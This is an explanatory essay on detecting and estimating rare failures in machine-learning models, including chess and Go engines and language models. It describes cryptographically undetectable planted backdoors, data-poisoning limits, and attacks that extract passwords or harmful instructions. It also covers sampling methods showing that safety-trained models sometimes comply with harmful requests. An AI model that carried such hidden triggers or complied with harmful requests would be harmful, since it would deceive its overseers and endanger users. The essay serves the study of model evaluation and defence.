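For a list of 1,000 entries, the average input is at most 48 changes from a violation when the rate is 1%, and at most 83 when the rate is one in a million. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), an earlier paper by the same team, shows that for long random strings of n bits, changing at most 1.17√n bits in each string is enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes.

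These numbers are less informative about real text than they seem, because words in a sentence are far from independent and changing 48 words in 1,000 will often change what the text means. For board games, the bound is too loose to be useful, even ignoring that pieces don't land on squares independently. On the 64 squares of a chessboard, it allows 12 changes at a rate of 1% and 21 at one in a million, by which point the position is a different one. On a Go board, it allows 29 and 50. Lan and colleagues needed only one or two extra stones to mislead KataGo, so the engine is much more vulnerable than this theorem could have predicted.

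### Violations that no practical search can find

A violation may exist without anyone being able to find it, even if a small change to an ordinary input would trigger it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can happen when someone plants the failure on purpose. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can alter the model so that, with a secret key, it can change the decision on any application by changing a few details. Without the key, nobody who queries the model can use a feasible amount of computation to find even one input on which it differs from the honestly trained version.

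The altered model does as well as the original on random tests, so its violation rate hardly changes. No directed search can find the violations without the key, yet almost any input has a severe one close to it. For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even complete access to the weights and training data doesn't help the client tell the two versions apart. No efficient test of a finished model can therefore show that it has no violations, because a robust model and a compromised one can give the same results on every such test.

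Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces failures this well hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) rules out producing them deliberately using only the labels of the training examples. If training on labelled examples can teach a model the hidden rule that decides when it fails, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no setting produced a hidden rule that worked for the attacker but that a defender couldn't reconstruct.

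The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the failure. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples, so finding the first one may still be difficult. The theorem also concerns planted rules, not ordinary mistakes. It is at most weak evidence that the mistakes a model picks up from its data follow patterns a tester could learn from a few known cases.

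*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) supports the searcher more directly. It shows that an efficient algorithm can find the nearby errors that the geometric argument predicts, provided the entries of an input are independent and errors aren't too rare. Specifically, the error rate must fall no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. The planted failures escape because they are much rarer than that. As a model's violation rate falls, its remaining violations might likewise become too rare for a search to be guaranteed to find them. That would make the model safer, but no test could confirm the improvement.

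### What an efficient bettor can gain

De Finetti's condition for consistent probabilities rules out every guaranteed profit, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, the logical induction criterion, which applies only to profits that an efficient computer program could find.

In their setting, a reasoner sets prices each day for statements of logic and mathematics, while a separate process slowly proves more and more of them. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells at those prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion, though their program is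 far too slow to use.

A trader can look for statements whose price, added to the price of their negation, comes to 1.10. Selling both guarantees a profit of 0.10. If the trader could keep finding new pairs forever, its gains would be unlimited, so a reasoner that satisfies the criterion must eventually stop making this mistake on any series of pairs that an efficient program can generate. The reasoner may make the mistake many times first, and the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. Contradictions that no efficient program can pick out may continue forever.

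The criterion therefore describes a reasoner whose violations never entirely disappear but become useless to an attacker in the long run. It is less reassuring about a deployed model with fixed weights. Such a model doesn't adjust its prices every day as the reasoner does, so anyone who finds a contradiction in it can bet on that contradiction repeatedly.

Dragonevskiy borrowed the idea in September 2026 for a test that can be run on a real model. The bettor may combine at most k claims, and a logical rule must connect them. At k = 2, the bettor can use a claim and its opposite, or two wordings of one claim. At k = 3, the bettor can also use rules such as transitivity: if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. A model passes at level k if no such bettor can guarantee a profit above a chosen amount per unit staked.

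For a fixed k, the work of checking every group of k claims grows only as a power of the number of claims, but it soon becomes large. A thousand claims form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. Consistency in every group of one size doesn't imply consistency in groups of the next size. If a model gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning, every pair of answers is consistent because the two chances add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%. If a ticket pays 1 when its candidate wins, a bettor who sells the model a third of a ticket on each candidate at those odds makes at least about 0.067.

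An experiment on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters suggests that repairs at one level can also fail to reach the next. Dragonevskiy trained the model against the best possible bettor at level two. The median profit on new claims and their opposites fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but the average profit on conjunctions, a level-three rule left out of the training, stayed at 0.07. Transitivity, another level-three rule, did improve in a follow-up experiment, so repairs can sometimes carry over between levels.

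Dragonevskiy also gives a reason why some contradictions might remain however much models are scaled. Suppose that half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally while 70% of those who deny it write informally. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 0.30, sell the same bet at 0.70, and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More data would bring the model closer to these contradictory answers.

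Dragonevskiy accepts that a predictor can reasonably use style as evidence about who wrote a text, but argues that the style of a user's question is no evidence about the claim itself. The theorem covers models trained purely to predict text, and later training as an assistant could close the gap. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, from smallest to largest, the average profit from switching between two question formats was 0.151, 0.021 and 0.064, which is no clear trend. The largest model gave most of its answers with near certainty, and Dragonevskiy concedes that some of its apparent consistency comes from overconfidence.

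### When a low error rate is enough

In some problems, a program that is right on most inputs can be turned into one that is right on all of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do this for linear functions, where L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y). Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (2016) explains their method.

Say that a program f agrees with a linear function L except on a share ε of its inputs, and that we want L(x) for one particular x. Somebody hostile may have picked x because f gets it wrong. Instead of asking for f(x), draw r at random from all the inputs and compute:

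f(x + r) − f(r)

Since r is random, f(r) is wrong with probability ε. For any fixed x, x + r is just as random, so f(x + r) is also wrong with probability ε. At least one of them is wrong with probability at most 2ε. When both are right, the method returns L(x + r) − L(r), which equals L(x). The method is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, including those on which f fails.

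For example, let L(x) be the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, so that L(10) = 70, and suppose f wrongly returns 3 for 10. With r = 55, f returns 51 for 10 + r = 65 and 82 for r. The difference is 51 − 82 = −31, which equals 70 modulo 101.

Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, a single round is right at least 98% of the time, and the most common answer from 11 rounds is wrong less than three times in 100 million.

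One can even do without knowing ε. Draw x and y at random and check whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), which is a consistency check. Let ρ be the violation rate. Goldreich proves that if ρ is below 1/6, then f agrees with some exactly linear function on all but a share 2ρ of inputs. To build that function, let φ(x) be the most common value of f(x + r) − f(r) over all r. For every x, at least a share 1 − 2ρ of the values of r give this result. Now take any x and y. For a random r, each of these three equations fails with probability at most 2ρ:

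φ(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

φ(y) = f(r) − f(r − y)

φ(x + y) = f(x + r) − f(r − y)

If 6ρ < 1, at least one r satisfies all three equations. Adding the first two then gives the third, so φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y) for every x and y.

If 300 random checks find no violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the violation rate ρ is below 1%. For this problem, a rate that low is enough to make the corrected program consistent on every input. The corrected program may still give wrong answers, since a program that always returns 0 is also linear.

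### Which consistency checks have this structure?

The method works because the answer to a chosen question x follows from the answers to other questions, each of which looks like a random draw on its own because the random value r completely hides x. In most checks used on engines and language models, the individual questions don't look like random draws.

| Check | Where the answer can also come from | Is each of those inputs a random draw? |
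|---|---|---|
| Linear function | f(x + r) and f(r) | Yes |
| Opposites | The opposite question | No, it concerns the same event |
| Paraphrases | Another wording | No, the subject stays the same |
| Rotated board | Seven other versions of the board | No, a rare pattern stays rare |
| Recommended move | The position after the move | No, it follows from the first position |
| Total probability | The event combined with a random second event | No, each combination still contains the event |

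The last row comes closest. A tester can choose the second event at random, but a question about whether both events will happen still mentions the first, and a model that misjudges the first event will probably misjudge the combination.

Some problems with ordinary numerical inputs do have enough structure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to remove planted failures without detecting them. The adapted method works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. This condition applies to the task, not the model, which a hostile company may have built.

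Adding a random r to the chosen input wouldn't work when inputs come from a bounded region, because the shifted point may fall outside it. Instead, the defence draws two points on a straight line with the chosen input, so that each point taken alone is a random draw. It then extends the line through the model's answers at those two points to estimate the answer at the chosen input, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions. Randomised defences that query the model only near the chosen input don't have this protection, since an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

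The method requires a model much more precise than the answer it produces. In the basic version for linear functions of n variables, an answer within δ of the truth requires a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 500 variables, the model has to be 10,000 times as precise as the answer. For a polynomial of degree d, the loss of precision grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is about four million for 500 variables and degree 2. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) presents a less demanding approach, which turns an accurate classifier into one with a proven margin of safety for most inputs. On the two spheres, however, if only a small share of points may remain vulnerable, the proven margin is much smaller than the best possible one.

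A tester can still use the partial structure of forecasts and game positions. Averaging a model's answers over several wordings of a question, or over the eight orientations of a board, removes errors that depend on the presentation. It doesn't remove the disagreements that Potash found under every wording, or the errors caused by a ring of stones, which is a ring in every orientation.

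## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 random questions has a 1% chance of including a failure. Over a million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which would mean about 2,500 failures daily at this rate. By the rule of three, a tester would need three million tests without a failure to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence.

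Several teams have tried to estimate rare failures with far fewer tests. Most study harmful or unwanted answers instead of contradictions, but their methods don't depend on the kind of failure.

### Forecasting the worst of many ordinary queries

A single harmless answer is weak evidence about how likely the model was to give a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a given behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 times and otherwise refuses, the request's elicitation probability is 0.0001, but a tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal.

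Small probabilities of this kind are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

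Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

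ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The forecast for the highest score among n queries is the score at which S equals 1/n on that line.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third at each step:

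| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

To test the method, the team had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances, and gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and to the base versions of both. For most of the tests, they measured a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model would respond with one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too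 low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A single forecast of this kind is therefore only a rough estimate.

The same line also gives the share of queries above any elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers n queries once each. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For a million queries with an elicitation probability of one in a million each, it would again be 63%.

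### When future queries differ from the sample

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may put it to new uses.

Even without such a change, a sample can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They found no trend with model size.

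In another of their experiments, users tried to make a model reveal a password. One especially effective kind of attack made up only 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts can't predict the effect of an attack that is missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy was to train the model on many sets of prompts until a forecast from a small part of each set matched the worst results in the rest. In tests with new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

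Similarity between test questions and real ones is also less reassuring than it sounds. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough. The differences can be entirely in inputs so rare that they barely affect those measures.

Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries, but their test was easy. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and used a random 30% of them to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. The unseen queries were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already in the sample, and there were only about twice as many of them as there were queries in the sample.

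### Making failures common, then correcting for it

In importance sampling, a tester deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause failures and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the altered draw, then:

failure rate = average over draws from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise ]

Suppose that failures normally occur once in a million inputs, and the altered draw makes each one 10,000 times more likely. Among 10,000 inputs, the tester will see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 0.0001) / 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to produce as many failures.

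Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating these probabilities on small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently, for example from the tokens common in Python code or Spanish text, and estimated how often a model would rank a target token as the most likely next token. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

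One way of finding useful inputs is to raise the probability of every token that tends to push the model towards the target. Another is to search the possible inputs one token at a time, favouring changes that move the model closer to the target. This search can find tokens that matter only in combination. It did better than the first method on the larger models, whose outputs depended more on such combinations.

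Both methods depend on finding inputs that produce the target. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, whatever the true rate. Wu and Hilton point out that any attack method can be used for importance sampling, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. The tester then gets an estimate of the failure rate as well as examples of failures, but a poor attack can make the estimate far too low.

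Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They keep the query fixed, alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The estimates also varied widely with the wording of a request. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of compliance was about five in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

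Without altering the model, Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy some answers and drop others so that the riskier groups get a larger share of the remaining computation, and adjust each answer's weight to keep each group's total probability the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, though poor groups make it less precise.

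### Estimates that need no example of failure

Estimating a failure rate doesn't always require a known failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ because the function behaves as if it were random. No feasible search can find the planted failures in the previous section either.

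To estimate rates without finding failures, Wu and Hilton look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their main method of this kind works as follows:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before it chooses the next token.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
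4. Count how many of these would make the model choose the target token.

With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect events far too rare to appear among the original inputs. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. In the original comparison, it did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

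*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) re-evaluated the methods with a different score and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had used a score that gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. The new score stays finite at zero, so it needs no such adjustment. It also lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

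Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and draws artificial activations from that distribution. It keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and varies them, and repeats the selection. If each stage keeps one in ten, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million.

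When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, the new method had the lowest error on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, recombination did better than the new method because its errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimating may be acceptable in safety testing, but a tester who uses recombination to compare two models could mistake a difference in bias for a difference in risk.

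Even the reference values are somewhat uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Artificial activations may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not guaranteed limits. All of these results come from models with at most four layers.

Sampling is not always necessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates how the distribution of a network's activations changes from one layer to the next. For simple networks with four hidden layers, this method beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But those networks had random weights, and a trained language model is much harder to analyse.

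### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used the failures of earlier versions of a system to find those of the final one. They studied one program that drove a simulated car, where a failure was hitting a wall, and another that kept a simulated human body standing, where a failure was a fall. Half-trained versions fail often, so their training records contain many examples. The team trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body. They then drew many possible starts, tested the final program on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed.

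The table gives the expected number of test runs needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median over five trained programs.

| Method | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starts with the highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

For the standing task, finding a failure took 77 hours with random starts and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train. Training the body-control program had taken about 300,000 runs, and a random test with a tenth as many runs would find no failures about three times in four.

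Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. To estimate the failure rate on the standing task to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. When they compared 50 versions saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The predictor helped the team choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

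The method depends on the final version failing on similar inputs to earlier versions. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates unrelated ones, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong inputs. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it may apply to KataGo, whose vulnerabilities appeared to change between checkpoints. Replaying the exact starting conditions that had caused failures during training was even less reliable. For one of the five body-control programs, it found no failures, although some remained.

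### Why these estimates don't limit an attacker

These methods estimate different quantities:

| Method | Quantity | Must it find failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Highest elicitation probability among n ordinary queries | No |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Failure rate over a known distribution of inputs | Yes |
| Wu and Hilton, activations | Failure rate over a known distribution of inputs | No |
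| Angell and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Failure rate over the answers to one query | Yes |
| Uesato and colleagues | Individual failures, or the failure rate over ordinary starts | Yes |

None of them estimates the worst result over all the inputs an attacker could choose, and even a perfect estimate of the failure rate and of the worst failure in ordinary use would leave it unknown. Suppose two models behave identically except on a set of inputs with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵, where one of them fails as badly as possible. Their failure rates differ by at most 10⁻¹⁵. In a billion ordinary uses, the chance of encountering any of those inputs is about one in a million, so the worst failure in those uses is almost certainly the same for both models. An attacker who knows one of the inputs can cause the severe failure on the first attempt.

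Extending the forecast to more queries doesn't help. The line that Jones and colleagues fit never levels off, so the forecast approaches 100% for every model as n grows. In the example above, it passes 50% at about 2.4 billion ordinary queries, but an attacker might need far more or far fewer attempts to find such a bad query.

Forecasts can still be useful against an attacker whose method doesn't change. The queries in Jones and colleagues' main experiment were already attempts to extract harmful information, so they forecast the best result of many attempts by one fixed attacker. An attacker who learns from each answer breaks the assumption that all the queries come from one distribution. For such attackers, methods that find real failures at least give a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

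### Applying the methods to consistency checks

Webb and colleagues used a staged method like Parulekar and Liu's to measure the stability of image classifiers, which is a form of consistency. Nobody appears to have applied any of these methods to contradictions in chess evaluations or language models' forecasts.

Extrapolating from the highest scores would be the easiest method to try, because every consistency check already yields a severity. The choice of scale would matter a great deal, however. In the published results for Leela's recommended moves, evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 2.6% of positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.2%. A straight line through these two points predicts a difference above 0.75 in about 0.009% of positions if frequency and severity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, but in only about 0.00004% if severity is plotted on a linear scale instead. The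 measured figure is about 0.01%.

| Scale for severity s | Predicted share above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| s | 0.00004% |
| Jones and colleagues' scale, −ln(−ln(s/2)) | 0.001% |
| ln s | 0.009% |

The second row divides the severity by 2, the largest possible difference, to get a number between 0 and 1. The prediction is still about ten times too low. The logarithm of the severity works very well here, but I chose it after I knew the answer. For rotated boards, the same scale gives a prediction nearly twice the measured figure. It must also fail for large enough samples, because it predicts a worst difference of about 2.7 among 400,000 positions, which is above the maximum of 2. A serious test would choose the scale using one half of the data and check the forecast on the other.

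Importance sampling would suit the rotated boards, since the team generated them at random and the probability of each board is known. The genetic search gave no estimate of the rate because the probability that it would produce a particular board is hard to calculate. A staged method would not need that probability and could use severity to define the stages. About 6% of the random boards had a difference above 0.1. Of those, about 10% exceeded 0.25, and of those, 15% exceeded 0.5. Each of these fractions is large enough to measure with a modest sample, and small random changes to the boards that pass each threshold would supply new candidates. Master games would be harder, because a random change may produce a position that no master would reach.

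A tester could use Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often random variation makes a language model's answers to a fixed pair of questions badly contradict each other. Estimates from activations would need more development, because a contradiction involves at least two runs of the model, whose activations are related.

The approach of Uesato and colleagues seems the most promising for comparing stronger and weaker engines. With one node, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, compared with 0.03% at 3,200 nodes. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 9,000 positions at one node and 3.3 million at 3,200. A tester could train a predictor on the one-node examples and run 3,200-node searches only on the positions it flags. If this found contradictions at 3,200 nodes much faster than random sampling, the stronger engine would be failing in some of the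 same kinds of positions as the weaker one. If it did no better than random sampling, the remaining failures might be of a new kind, or the predictor might be poor. Testing the predictor on fresh positions at one node would help distinguish these two explanations.

The same idea may work less well for language models. Cao and colleagues compared wordings and found that the worst one differed from model to model, so a predictor trained on a small model's contradictions might not predict a large model's well. Training the predictor on several earlier versions of the same model would be a better first experiment.
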